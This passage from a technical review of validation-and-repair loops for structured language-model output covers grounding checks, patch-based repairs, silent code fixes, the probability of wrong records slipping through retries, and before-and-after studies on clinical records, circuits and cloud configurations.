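total is the amount the customer stated. Copy it from the message and do not
recalculate it. Do not change item_count just to match the list.
```

Wording makes the false repair less likely but cannot prevent it. A grounding rule added to `check`, which would now need the customer's message as an input, can:

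```python
    if str(order["total"]) not in numbers(message):
        errors.append(f"total is {order['total']}, which is not in the customer's message")
```

The number 140 is in the message and 120 is not, so this rule accepts the complete record and rejects the false one. It works here because the amounts are in whole euros. Prices with cents would need a different pattern, and messages that state no total would need a schema that allows `null`.

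The rule checks only that the number occurs somewhere in the message. It therefore accepts a record with two lamps at €60 and four chairs at €5, which also adds up to 140 and uses only numbers from the message. Checking that every number in the message also occurs in the record exposes the error, because the customer's 30 and 1 are missing. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), on checking data extracted from business documents, describes a more precise search that looks for a value near an expected label such as "Total:" and gives a lower score to a number in the wrong role.

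Stricter grounding can also lower accuracy. When Handschuh and colleagues required word-for-word quotations from an open model with 8 billion parameters, the rule rejected correct values and accuracy fell to 45%, compared with 60% for the model alone.

Another defence is to keep the model from changing parts of its output that don't need repair. *From Fluent Text to Ontology-Compatible Definitions* (2026) applies this to ontologies, which are formal vocabularies that define terms and the relations between them. A model writes a definition in prose, then expresses it as logical statements. If a statement refers to a term that does not exist, the model rewrites both the prose and the logic. If the statements contradict the rest of the ontology, the model corrects only the logic, so it cannot remove the contradiction by changing what the term means.

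For the order, the program could lock `total` once the grounding rule has confirmed it. In *Metamodel-Guided Model Generation with Layered Constraints* (2025), a specialist lists the operations a repair may use, and code then checks each repair against the domain rules, the original task and the protected content together. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), the system restores the previous version if a repaired optimisation model no longer runs or no longer has a solution. It doesn't catch a model that runs but solves a different problem from the one the user described.

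Some rules reject correct answers. In *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability* (2026), the repair prompt lists the violated fields and constraints and includes an instruction to preserve clinical accuracy. But the schema allows only `true` for its safety flags, so the validator reports an error whenever the model answers `false`. The model can then pass only by changing the answer to `true`, even if `false` was correct.

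### Field-by-field repair in the laser study

*Information Extraction of Nested Complex Structure of Quantum Cascade Lasers* (Fang, Lü and colleagues, 2026) describes a tiered repair system for records much larger than the order. A quantum cascade laser is a semiconductor light source made of hundreds of layers, each a few nanometres thick. The pipeline extracts each laser's wavelength and the material, thickness and doping of its layers from research papers.

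The same schema guides the extraction and the checks. Code handles format errors without a model call, by removing Markdown formatting and checking the brackets. To find value errors, code checks each number against the range in the schema and compares fields, for example to confirm that the lists of materials, widths and doping values have the same length. If a field fails, the program sends only that field back to the model, with the expected units, the range or the rule the field broke.

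In the order example, this would mean asking the model for the date alone. Field-by-field repair keeps the model from damaging correct parts of the record, which matters when the record has dozens of layers. It works less well when the program has to guess which field is wrong. For example, if there are 16 widths and 15 materials, the program can't determine whether the model invented a width or skipped a material.

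Fang and colleagues reduced this problem by having the model write one object per layer, with its own material and width, instead of parallel lists. One omission then no longer shifts every later value.

Their main example of a value error is a misplaced decimal point. The model wrote layer widths as 0.38 and 1.3 instead of 3.8 and 13.0, probably because it confused nanometres with ångströms, which are ten times smaller. Neither kind of check would have sent these values back, because the printed schema allows any width from 0 to 30 nanometres and the error doesn't change the length of the lists.

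The researchers tested 12 models on 42 papers with human-verified records. The average F1 score, computed over the extracted fields, rose from 64.7 with ordinary prompting to 70.4 with the full pipeline. The best model, Kimi K2 Thinking, reached 83.4. GLM-4.6 gained 24.1 points, while GPT-5 Chat lost 9.8.

These figures do not show whether the repairs helped, because the full pipeline also gave the model a detailed schema and the new layout, and Fang and colleagues did not measure the correction loop separately. The layout alone may explain much of the gain, since they reported an advantage for it of 5.2 points in one comparison and 1.8 in another.

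### Repair by patch

Instead of returning a field or a record, the model can return only an edit. The usual notation is JSON Patch, which *What Else Needs Fixing?* (2026) defines as an ordered list of operations, each with an action (replace, add or remove), a path to the element and a new value. The complete repair of the order's first draft takes two operations:

```json
[ {"op": "add", "path": "/items/-",
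   "value": {"name": "cable", "quantity": 4, "unit_price": 5}},
  {"op": "replace", "path": "/delivery_date", "value": "2026-03-12"} ]
```

The `-` in the first path adds the cables to the end of the list. Code applies the patch to the rejected record and runs the validator again. The patch leaves everything else unchanged, and an engineer can read exactly what the model changed. The false repair would appear as replacements at `/item_count` and `/total`, and a program that protects `/total` could reject the patch before applying any of it.

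In *ContractRL*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to repair function calls. They used code to damage valid calls, for instance by deleting a required field or changing a value's type. The model received the damaged call, the schema, an error code, the path of the faulty field and the history of earlier repairs. It could return a patch of up to two operations or abstain. Code rejected any patch that was malformed or touched a protected field, then applied the others and ran the validator on the results. The model had at most two attempts.

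Hu and colleagues compared this design with three others that received the same information. They ran 192 cases with each of five random seeds and counted a repair as successful if the call then did what it was meant to do in a test environment:

| Method | Successful repairs | Tokens written | Unrelated edits per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record again | 91.5% | 137.2 | 0.19 |
| Whole record with constrained decoding | 88.8% | 146.1 | 0.17 |
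| Plain patch | 90.8% | 44.9 | 0.05 |
| ContractRL | 93.6% | 34.4 | 0.02 |

Plain patches succeeded about as often as rewriting the whole record, or very slightly less often, but with them the model wrote a third as much text and made about a quarter as many unrelated edits. ContractRL's higher success rate must therefore come from what the researchers added to the patches: the filter on edits, the option to abstain, and reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful repairs). In a separate comparison, the design succeeded in 91.9% of cases without reinforcement learning and 93.8% when fully trained. Removing the filter from the trained version lowered its rate to 89.7%.

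The test favoured patches in one respect, because the researchers had used code to introduce each error and so could give the model the right path. When they deliberately supplied a wrong path, success fell from 93.2% to 77.9%. A validator for real replies can report only where a rule failed. In the order, it would naturally report the count error at `/item_count`, but the mistake is in `/items`, so a model that edits the reported field will produce the false repair. Success was also lower for errors in several fields at once (79.5%) than for an error in a single field of a flat record (95.1%).

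Programmers face a similar choice when models edit code. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) describes complete files as natural for a model to write but wasteful, and conventional diffs, which list only the changed lines, as short but often inaccurate. It proposes edits that replace whole blocks or functions. For the order, the equivalent would be to return the entire `items` list, which is longer than a patch but lets the model recheck all the items together.

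### Correcting errors silently in code

Code can also repair a reply without telling the model or the user. This is usually the best option for pure format errors, because it leaves the values unchanged. When Verma recalculated failure rates as if code had removed the code fences, the share of rejected replies fell from 66.1% to 44.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 21.4% to 9.6% for Claude Sonnet 5.

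*Verifiable LLM-Guided Focal SMT Solving for Quantified Arrays* (2026), in which a model makes suggestions to an automatic logic solver, never calls the model just to repair a format. If the reply does not parse, code takes these steps in order:

1. Remove the model's reasoning if it is between tags.
2. Take the contents of the first code fence.
3. Delete stray commas and correct the quotation marks around field names.
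4. If the reply seems to break off, keep the longest part that parses.

If nothing works, the program treats the reply as empty. It also discards any suggestion that fails a later check rather than rewriting it. This suits a system that can do without some suggestions. The last step would be dangerous for the order, because a reply that broke off before the cables could become a valid two-line record if the schema did not require the fields after the cables.

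Format repairs can easily change content too. *GutenOCR* (2026), on models that read text from images of documents, describes a clean-up step that fixes brackets and commas, standardises field names, and moves coordinates that fall outside the image to its edge. Moving the coordinates alters the model's answer, because a box that ran off the page becomes one that fits.

Handschuh and colleagues exclude silent correction from their pattern. They consider even turning the German "ja" into "yes" a guess, and they accept a correction without a new model call only if it follows logically from facts the system already trusts. This is strict, but a developer who expects German replies could list "ja" in advance as a permitted spelling, which would make the conversion a rule that others can inspect.

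Their caution is easier to justify for numbers. `item_count` and `total` are useful checks because they can disagree with the list. If code set them to the length of the list and the sum of the lines, the order would always be consistent, but this would make the false repair every time the list was wrong.

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) measured this trade-off on services that return wrong counts without reporting an error. One version of the software withheld the answer whenever a check failed, and the other, called auto-repair, tried to recover the right count. The researchers ran both on 216 tasks with six kinds of fault that they had written after finishing the method:

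| Response to a failed check | Correct | Wrong | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the answer | 41 | 53 | 122 |
| Auto-repair | 79 | 102 | 35 |

Auto-repair gave 38 more correct answers and 49 more wrong ones. In each of those 49 cases, the check had detected the fault, but the software then returned a wrong count marked as verified. It did better on the kinds of fault it was designed for, recovering the true count 57.3% of the time. Whether auto-repair is worth the risk depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

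A program that corrects replies in code should keep the original reply, run the validator again on the corrected one, and count the corrections. In *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), a study of models in a game between a hider and a seeker, for example, the parser recovers a move from broken JSON only if the reply contains exactly one complete field for the final action. It did so in 24 of 5,000 decisions by one model playing the seeker, and the paper reports that number with the results. If the researchers improve the parser, they run the games again rather than apply it to old ones, because a different move would have changed everything that followed.

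## What a repair loop can guarantee in theory

The auto-repair software produced 38 more correct counts and 49 more wrong ones. Any loop that sends rejected replies back to a model risks adding wrong answers along with correct ones, and what the balance depends on can be worked out with simple probability.

A model's first reply is correct with probability c, wrong and rejected by the validator with probability v, or wrong but accepted with probability u, so c + v + u = 1. For now, we assume that the validator never rejects a correct reply.

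### Blind retries

If each blind retry is independent of earlier attempts and has the same probability v of rejection as the first attempt, a share v² of requests is still rejected after one retry and v^(k+1) after k retries. Coverage, the share of requests that end with an accepted record, is therefore 1 − v^(k+1).

Retries increase the shares of correct and wrong records by the same factor. After k retries, the correct share is c × (1 + v + … + v^k) and the valid but wrong share is u × (1 + v + … + v^k). This factor cancels, so the share of wrong records among accepted ones stays at u/(c + u), however many retries the program allows.

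With c = 0.85, v = 0.10 and u = 0.05, 100 requests turn out like this on average:

| Retries | Correct | Valid but wrong | Still rejected | Wrong share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85 | 5 | 10 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 93.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 5.6% |
| 2 | 94.35 | 5.55 | 0.1 | 5.6% |

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves a general version of this for systems that draw many answers and submit one that a checker accepted. The chance of success is the chance that the checker accepts at least one answer, multiplied by the share of accepted answers that are correct. More draws push the first factor towards 1 but don't change the second, which Iyengar calls the precision ceiling. In the example it is 94.4%.

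A better validator or a better model raises the ceiling. If a new rule caught three of the five wrong records, u would fall to 0.02 and the wrong share to 2.3%. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on training models in mathematics, expresses the wrong share in terms of the model's ability and the checker's error rate. The validator in the example accepts one in three wrong replies (5 of 15). If it checked replies from a model that is right only half the time, it would accept about 17 wrong records for every 50 correct ones, a wrong share of 25%.

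Measured shares of wrong answers can be even higher. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026), agents wrote programs to retrieve European statistics. Of the programs that ran, 64.8% gave a wrong answer in the worst of four test conditions and 20.7% did in the best.

### Reprompts that include the error

An error message changes the odds. Let a reprompt turn a rejected reply into a correct record with probability r and into a valid but wrong one with probability w. Otherwise the validator rejects it again. After one round, the correct share is c + vr, the valid but wrong share is u + vw, and the wrong share of accepted records is

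(u + vw) / (c + u + v(r + w)).

The wrong share among all accepted outputs is a weighted average of u/(c + u), the wrong share among accepted first attempts, and w/(r + w), the wrong share among accepted repairs. Repair therefore raises the overall wrong share whenever w/(r + w) is larger than u/(c + u).

If r = 0.6 and w = 0.3, then of the 10 rejected replies, 6 become correct, 3 become valid but wrong, and 1 fails again. The loop ends with 91 correct records, 8 wrong ones and 1 rejection. A third of the accepted repairs are wrong, which raises the share of accepted records that are wrong from 5.6% to 8.1%.

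One blind retry also left 1 rejection. A developer who tracks only the pass rate would see 99% in both cases and not notice that the reprompt let through 2.5 more wrong records per hundred. The pass rate gives only the sum r + w, and separating the two requires checking repaired records against the truth.

The value of w is probably high for errors like the wrong count in the order, where the false repair is easier than the true one, and low for errors like a date in the wrong format.

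The reprompt may still be better than giving up. Compared with no retry, it adds 6 correct records and 3 wrong ones, so it is worthwhile if a wrong record does less than twice as much harm as a correct one does good, both measured against a rejection. In general, the limit is r/w. A shop where an employee can handle a rejected order in two minutes, but a wrong delivery means a return, would probably do better not to reprompt.

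### Damage to fields that were already right

Asking the model to rewrite the whole record can also corrupt fields that were correct. Suppose a record has 40 correct fields besides the faulty one, and each independently has a 0.01 probability of changing to a wrong value in the rewrite. All 40 stay correct with probability 0.99^40, or about 0.67, so about 33% of repairs damage at least one field. After three such repairs, the chance of at least one damaged field is about 70%. The rules would miss most of this damage, because few can detect that a phone number has changed from one valid number to another.

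The 1% error rate and the independence of the fields are both assumptions. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, had 19 models carry out pairs of edits that should cancel out, such as splitting a ledger by expense category and merging it again. Over 20 edits, the three best models corrupted about a quarter of the content on average. These edits are much harder than copying 40 fields, so that rate does not apply here. But the errors were sparse and severe. If repair errors are also clustered, the same 1% average rate would affect fewer than 33% of repairs but damage more fields in each affected one.

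Rewriting fewer fields reduces the risk. At the same 1% risk per field, a request for three related fields damages one of them in only about 3% of repairs. *POLAR-Bench* (2026), a privacy test for AI agents, repaired its test data this way, regenerating only the fields that had failed a check and keeping the original if a repair failed. *Solvita* (2026), on competitive programming, compared patches with full rewrites under the same limit of eight iterations. GPT-5.4 solved 82.4% of the problems with patches and 75.8% with rewrites. The gap may differ for records, because the parts of a program depend on each other more than the fields of a typical record do.

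### Sound and complete validators

A validator is sound if it accepts only correct outputs, and complete if it accepts every correct output.

Soundness makes u and w zero, so everything the loop accepts is correct, however weak the model or badly worded the messages. Soundness does not guarantee that the loop accepts anything. In *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) attribute the soundness of such a system to its checkers and its completeness to the model's ability to produce the right candidate. In their planning experiments, the loop still had not produced a valid plan for many requests after ten rounds.

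Sound validators are possible where rules can express the whole requirement. Code can establish that a meeting fits everyone's calendar, but not that a record contains what a customer ordered, because the only evidence of the order is a message in ordinary language. The order check is sound only for the narrower claim that the lines add up to the total, and developers make mistakes when they treat passing it as proof that the record matches what the customer ordered.

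Grounding rules come closer to guaranteeing true records, but a record can match its source and still be false if the source is misleading. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) describes a spreadsheet that displays a budget of $1,000 while the software that extracts its text for the model returns 1,000,000. A record with the larger number would pass a check against the extracted text. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) reports tests in which planted false information ended up in industrial records in 74% to 97% of trials, depending on the task, and recommends comparing several sources.

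A complete checker never rejects a correct reply. Suppose the order check also rejects 10 of the 85 correct replies because their totals include a delivery charge. Then c falls to 0.75, v rises to 0.20, and the share of accepted records that are wrong goes up from 5.6% to 6.3%, although the model is no worse. Gundawar and colleagues found this kind of fault in a meeting-scheduling benchmark. The checker accepted only one meeting time even when several would have worked, so they changed it to accept all of them.

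False alarms do more harm when the program reprompts, because the model then tries to repair a correct record. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, calculate when another repair is worth the risk. Let α be the probability that a repair makes a wrong output correct, β the probability that it makes a correct output wrong, and b the probability that the current output is correct. One more repair changes the probability of a correct output by (1 − b)α − bβ, so it helps only while b is below α/(α + β).

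With α = 0.6 (the value of r above) and β = 0.33 (from the 40 fields), the threshold is about 0.65. Suppose a faulty rule rejects 10 records, 7 of which are correct. After a repair, about 4.7 of those 7 are still correct and 1.8 of the other 3 have become correct, so the total drops from 7 to 6.5. The true damage rate is probably higher than 0.33, because the repair message is an instruction to change something.

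Wu and colleagues measured thresholds from 0.95 down to 0.29 on small models. In a favourable setting, five rounds of repair raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 74.0% to 87.5%. With a deliberately mismatched prompt, accuracy fell from 70.0% to 11.6%. Because they repaired every answer regardless of the verdict, this drop is a worst case for a loop that stops once an answer passes, but it shows how much β can vary with the prompt.

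### Rules that no true answer can satisfy

For some inputs, no true answer can pass the rules. This happens when a rule requires at least two cars and the owner has one, or when a list of permitted dose units omits the unit on the prescription. The safety flags in *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability* have the same effect.

In these cases c and r are zero, and the loop can only fail or accept a false record. Retries make a false record more likely. If a model invents a value in 5% of its attempts and otherwise produces something the validator rejects, three blind retries raise the chance that the loop accepts an invented record from 5% to about 19%.

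Models invent values far more often than that when a schema requires them. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) gave 13 models a social-media post with counts of likes and replies but none of the replies, and asked how people had reacted. GPT-5.5 made up a reaction in 2% of its prose answers and in all 40 of its answers to a schema with required fields. Nine other models also reached 100% with that schema. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke the schema all 40 times and explained in prose why it could not fill in the fields. A validator would reject those 40 replies, and a repair loop would then ask for the missing values again.

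Some models don't use `null` or "insufficient evidence" even when the schema permits it. With this option available, GPT-5.5 never invented a value, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented values in 90% of trials and the nine open-weight models in 60% to 100%. Usman also ran five of the open-weight models with constrained decoding that allowed the option, and in 203 trials they never chose it for the three fields that mattered.

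A developer can also tell the model which false value to enter when the real one is missing. *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for extracting data from images, instructs models to fill a missing required text with `#` and a missing choice from a fixed list with the first permitted value, unless the schema sets a default. A program can recognise `#` as a placeholder, but it can't tell whether the first permitted value is a placeholder or a real answer.

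### Where the assumptions break

Retries on the same request are not independent draws, because some requests are harder than others. According to Iyengar, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves problems in a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time on average. The measured rates for each problem imply that ten tries would solve only 61% of them, compared with 96% if all the problems were equally hard. The difference arises because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

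In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove that the formula for independent tries gives an upper limit on coverage when problems vary in difficulty. However many tries are allowed, coverage cannot exceed the share of problems that the model has some chance of solving.

The wrong share of accepted records also stops being constant when some requests are harder than others. Suppose 10 of the 100 requests are hard, and replies to them are correct 20% of the time, valid but wrong 20% and rejected 60%. The other 90 are easy enough that the first attempts still give 85 correct records, 5 wrong ones and 10 rejections overall. One blind retry now gives about 90 correct records, 6.3 wrong ones and 3.8 rejections, where the simple model predicted 93.5, 5.5 and 1. The wrong share rises to 6.6% because most of the retries go to the hard requests.

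The first-try success rate is not enough to predict how much retries will help. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) tested arithmetic under 320 combinations of model, number base, operation and length. Allowing 32 attempts was enough to solve every problem in 235 of them, but not in the other 85. Some combinations with a success rate near zero improved greatly with more attempts, while others never produced a correct answer.

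This limits theorems that guarantee a loop will finish. *The 4/δ Bound* (2025) describes a system that writes and verifies code in four stages, each of which succeeds with probability δ per attempt. A stage then takes 1/δ attempts on average and the whole process 4/δ, which is between 5 and 11 for the values of δ the paper gives as typical. With enough attempts the process is certain to finish, provided that δ is above zero at every stage, but δ is zero when the model cannot solve the request or no reply can satisfy a rule.

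Error messages can also raise or lower the odds of success. In *Failing to Explore*, silent retries worked better than feedback, and 1 − r − w was larger than v. The paper allowed up to 20 silent retries per episode before showing the model any message.

The odds can also change from one round to the next. If the validator's error rates stay fixed and it accepts correct outputs more often than wrong ones, the pass rate and the share of correct outputs rise and fall together. Wu and colleagues point out that the two can move in opposite directions when the error rates change. This is plausible in a repair loop, because each message removes an error that a rule covers and leaves the errors that no rule covers.

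A developer therefore has to measure r and w instead of assuming them. Wu and colleagues estimated α and β from at most 300 pairs of outputs from before and after a repair, with each output labeled correct or incorrect. The same method would work for records if someone compared a sample of repaired records with their sources. Separate figures for each rule make sense, since a date format and a mismatched total are unlikely to have the same w.

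## Before-and-after studies: how many rejected outputs become valid

The easiest way to measure a repair loop is to check the same cases for validity twice, on the model's first replies and on the loop's final outputs. This gives r + w, the chance that a rejected reply ends up passing. It does not show whether the repaired records are correct or whether blind retries would have done as well.

Percentage-point gains are hard to compare between studies because they depend on how many replies failed at first. If 95 of 100 replies are already valid, reprompting can add at most five points. The share of rejected replies that become valid is a better basis for comparison.

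### Three small models and 320 clinical cases

The most detailed example is the July 2026 study *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability*. Its author ran three open models locally (Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma2 9B) and had each write a structured record for 320 short cases in ten medical specialties, giving 960 model-case pairs. The author based the cases on guidelines and textbooks, not real patients. Each record included a diagnostic code, a procedure code, a medication frequency, a dosage unit, a confidence score and two safety flags. The prompt already contained the schema's rules and two sample records, and the temperature was zero.

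The validator checked each required field against the usual format rules for presence, type, permitted values, pattern and numeric range, in that order. If a field was missing or had the wrong type, the validator recorded the error and moved on to the next field. None of these rules compares two fields or counts items, so the study covers only format errors, not quantity errors or logical conflicts.

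After a rejection, the model received the case, its own record, the list of errors and the schema, and wrote the record again. The loop allowed three repairs. This table gives the number of valid records, out of 320 per model:

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma2 9B | All 960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reply | 293 | 275 | 286 | 854 |
| After one repair | 313 | 306 | 312 | 931 |
| After two repairs | 318 | 315 | 317 | 950 |
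| After three repairs | 318 | 315 | 317 | 950 |

The loop repaired 96 of the 106 rejected records (91%), and the third repair attempt fixed no additional records. Most records passed on the first attempt, so the process averaged 1.11 to 1.20 model calls per record, depending on the model.

Of the 106 rejected records, 54 had a value outside a permitted list, 48 had a code in the wrong format, two had a wrong type, and two had a number out of range. The author counted only the first error in each record, so the records may have contained more. Typical errors were "BD" for twice daily, where the schema requires the American "BID", and `CPT_74140`, where it requires the bare number `74140`. The author also lists the difference between `I21.0` and `I210` as a format error, although the paper's description of the schema makes the decimal point optional. If the validation code was stricter than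 the description, some rejections were false alarms.

These errors are very easy to repair because the right value is usually in the rejected record under another spelling, and the reprompt specifies the field and the rule. A short conversion table in code could have handled "BD" and the `CPT_` prefix without a model call, and the author suggests combining coded and model-based repair in future work. The 91% is therefore a poor guide to errors like the missing cables in the order, where the model has to find something it overlooked.

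### What the clinical figures leave out

No record went from valid to invalid, because a record that passes leaves the loop at once and no later call can damage it. This weakens the study's statistical test, McNemar's test, which compares the number of records that improved with the number that got worse and assumes that either change is possible. Since records here could only improve, six repairs would be enough for a significant result (p = 0.03), whatever caused them.

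The study counted whole records as valid or invalid and did not measure clinical correctness. If a repair corrected the frequency and also replaced the diagnosis with another well-formed code, the record would count as a success.

A well-formed code that does not exist would pass too, because the validator checks only its form. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (Hartnett, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that other small open models wrote codes such as `Z99.999W`, which looks like a diagnostic code but corresponds to none. A validator can catch these by looking up each code in the current official list. The validation service of FHIR, a standard for exchanging health data, can do this, but the study did not use it.

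In the section on limits, the author acknowledges that the results depend on the chosen schema, that the validator does not confirm that a code exists, that the cases are not live health records, and that a compliant record may be clinically wrong. The author also mentions the small number of models, the fixed schema and the single-turn prompts, but not the safety flags, which are a more serious problem.

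The two flags record whether allergies and drug interactions have been checked, and the schema accepts only `true`. A model that answers `false` because nobody has checked the patient's allergies gets the same type of error as one that writes "BD". The 54 errors in permitted values may include some of these `false` answers, but the published table does not separate them from wrong abbreviations. In this design, a doctor cannot conclude from a `true` in the final record that anyone has checked the patient's allergies. It would be safer to accept `false` as valid and have the surrounding program hold the prescription until a person has made the check.

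The dosage unit has a similar problem, and here the loop's failure was probably the better outcome. The schema permits mg, ml, g, mcg and units. One of the ten records that never passed used mg/kg/hour, a normal unit for infusion rates. At 0.5 mg/kg/hour, a patient weighing 80 kilograms receives 40 mg every hour. If the model had changed only the unit to "mg", the record would have passed with a dose of 0.5 mg. As the theory of unsatisfiable rules predicts, the record could only fail or pass with false data. The author proposes sending such cases to a person but did not test this step.

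### ASPIRO, an early version of the loop

The method is older than these models. Vejvar and Fujimoto (2023) used it in *ASPIRO* to turn database facts into reusable sentence templates. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as Mario, creator, Shigeru Miyamoto. The model had to write a template such as "`<subject>` was created by `<object>`", which works for any pair with the same relation.

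A parser checked that each template contained `<subject>` exactly once, `<object>` exactly once, and no other placeholder. The first two checks are quantity rules. If a template broke a rule, the program sent it back with the errors to a "stack" of models, where each retry could go to a different model. In the experiments, one model wrote the first draft, and either the same model or one other handled all the retries. Templates that passed then went through a statistical check of their content, and those with low scores got one more model call.

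OpenAI's text-davinci-003 drafted 719 faulty templates on a dataset with 4,299 relations. Up to five retries with GPT-3.5 Turbo cut this to 239, a reduction of 67%. Across four combinations of prompt and first model, the best setup removed 50% to 74% of the faulty templates.

In Vejvar and Fujimoto's tests with text-davinci-003, improving the first prompt reduced faulty outputs more than reprompting did. Asking for JSON with extra fields to guide the model cut the number of faulty drafts from 719 to 94 before any retry.

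The choice of repair model also mattered. On a smaller dataset, text-davinci-003 produced 21 faulty templates. Five retries with the same model still left 21, while five with GPT-3.5 Turbo left 11. Vejvar and Fujimoto got each count from a single run, so differences of a few templates may be chance.

The parser could not check meaning. "`<subject>` created `<object>`" obeys all three rules, but it would make Mario the creator of Miyamoto.

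### Circuits and cloud configurations

Hedayati Pirouzan (2026), in *Validation and Simulation Catch Different Errors*, used the before-and-after design to study electronic circuits. GPT-4o mini described each circuit as a list of components and connections. The validator checked that the circuit had a ground, that no connection point was attached to only one pin, and that no power source was shorted. For 45 circuits, Hedayati Pirouzan saved the versions before and after repair and also ran both in a simulator, whose results were not used in the repair loop.

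The number of valid circuits rose from 18 to 38. The number that ran in the simulator rose only from 35 to 41, with seven gained and one lost, and the number with the requested components from 30 to 32. The loop mostly fixed what its own validator measured. No circuit went from valid to invalid, but one repair broke a circuit that had worked. That circuit, a temperature sensor, had a loose connection, which the model closed by adding a resistor. The repaired circuit passed the validator, but another component was left shorted and the circuit no longer ran in the simulator.

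The benefit also depended heavily on the model. In the full set of 150 circuits, GPT-4o mini's drafts triggered repair 67 times, and 44 of those circuits became valid. A stronger model's drafts triggered it three times.

*Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Jouini, 2026) studied configuration files for Terraform, a program that sets up cloud services. Each file had to pass three checks in order: Terraform's validation, a trial plan of the changes, and policy rules specific to the task. With up to three repairs, GPT-4o's pass rate rose from 70.4% to 84.4%, and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B's rose from 45.7% to 62.9%.

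GPT-4o's failures fell from 27 to 8 at the first check and from 19 to 7 at the second, but policy failures rose from 9 to 14 because files that used to fail earlier now reached the last check. When Jouini put the policy rules into the prompt, 93.0% of files passed, so the model had often lacked information that the error messages did not include.

The studies compare as follows:

| Study | Valid at first | Valid after repair | Share of rejected outputs repaired |
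|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical records, three models | 854 of 960 | 950 | 91% |
| Hedayati Pirouzan, GPT-4o mini | 18 of 45 | 38 | 74% |
| Vejvar and Fujimoto, text-davinci-003 drafts | 3,580 of 4,299 | 4,060 | 67% |
| Jouini, GPT-4o | 131 of 186 | 157 | 47% |
| Jouini, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 85 of 186 | 117 | 32% |

The share of valid outputs rose by 44 percentage points for the circuits and 10 for the clinical records, but the clinical loop repaired a larger share of its rejected outputs. The share repaired tends to be higher when the error message gives more of the correction. A wrong abbreviation needs one substitution from a known list, but when a small model invents a Terraform setting, the error message shows only that the setting is not allowed and doesn't give the correct name.

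### How fast the gains level off

Even if reprompting works equally well in every round, each round repairs fewer replies than the last because fewer rejected replies are left. The share of the remaining rejected replies that each round repairs shows whether further attempts are still useful.

A study of length limits makes a good comparison with the clinical records. Arvan, Haeri and colleagues (2026), in *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, had GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 answer patients' questions from hospital notes in at most 75 words. The provider enforced the format, and 95% of the errors in the test runs were answers with too many words. The test runs produced 470 answers to 47 questions. The counts in the last column come from the published percentages:

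| Repair | Clinical records repaired | Answers repaired |
|---|---|---|
| First | 77 of 106 (73%) | 40 of 168 (24%) |
| Second | 19 of 29 (66%) | 63 of 128 (49%) |
| Third | 0 of 10 (0%) | 23 of 65 (35%) |
| Fourth | Not run | 33 of 42 (79%) |

In the clinical loop, the first two reprompts worked well, but the third repaired none of the ten remaining records. At the earlier rate, it would have repaired about seven. Like the infusion record, some of the ten probably could not pass without a false value. The loop's design may also have contributed. Each reprompt contained only the latest record and its errors, so at temperature zero, a model that returned the same record twice would receive the same reprompt and give the same reply again.

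Word-limit violations took more attempts to fix, but they kept falling with each retry. A model can replace "BD" with "BID" in one step, but it cannot easily count its own words, and an answer cut from 85 words to 78 still fails. The prompt also asked for 70 to 75 words, which left little room for error. With only two retries, 86.2% of the answers would have been valid. Arvan and colleagues report 98.1% after the fifth attempt and 100% at the end, although the stated maximum is five attempts, so the first answer apparently did not count as one. They did not have clinicians evaluate the answers, and the pass rate does not show whether the shortened ones lost anything a patient needed.

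Cloud configurations show both patterns. In the Terraform study, 83% of GPT-4o's tasks passed within two attempts and 16% failed all four, so almost none first passed on the third or fourth. In *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that success rates rose much more slowly for AWS templates, which had to pass two checks and then deploy successfully. The average success rate of six models was 24.6% on the first attempt, 51.6% by the fifth, 70.7% by the tenth and 74.8% by the fifteenth.

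Part of this slowness came from the procedure itself, because the first two reprompts at each check identified only the check that had failed, and the model didn't get the full error message until the third. Claude 3.5 also needed more attempts when it saw only the latest template and error (5.41 on average) than when it saw the whole conversation (4.55), because without the history it often reintroduced mistakes it had already corrected.

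In *Is Three the Magic Number?*, Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) ran five tools that write, test or translate code, with three models and up to ten repairs each. The first three to four repairs brought most of the gain. From the fifth on, no repair raised a tool's average completion rate by more than 6% of its previous value. They used low-cost models and did not repeat the runs.

Their results also show how much the "before" figure depends on the first prompt. They tested two versions of one tool. When the first prompt included the tests that the code had to pass, the first repair raised the completion rate by 4.6%. When the tests reached the model only through error messages, the first repair raised it by 871%, and after that the two versions behaved alike. Most of the larger gain came from giving the model requirements that the developer could have put in the first prompt.

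## Controlled experiments: does the error message help more than another try?

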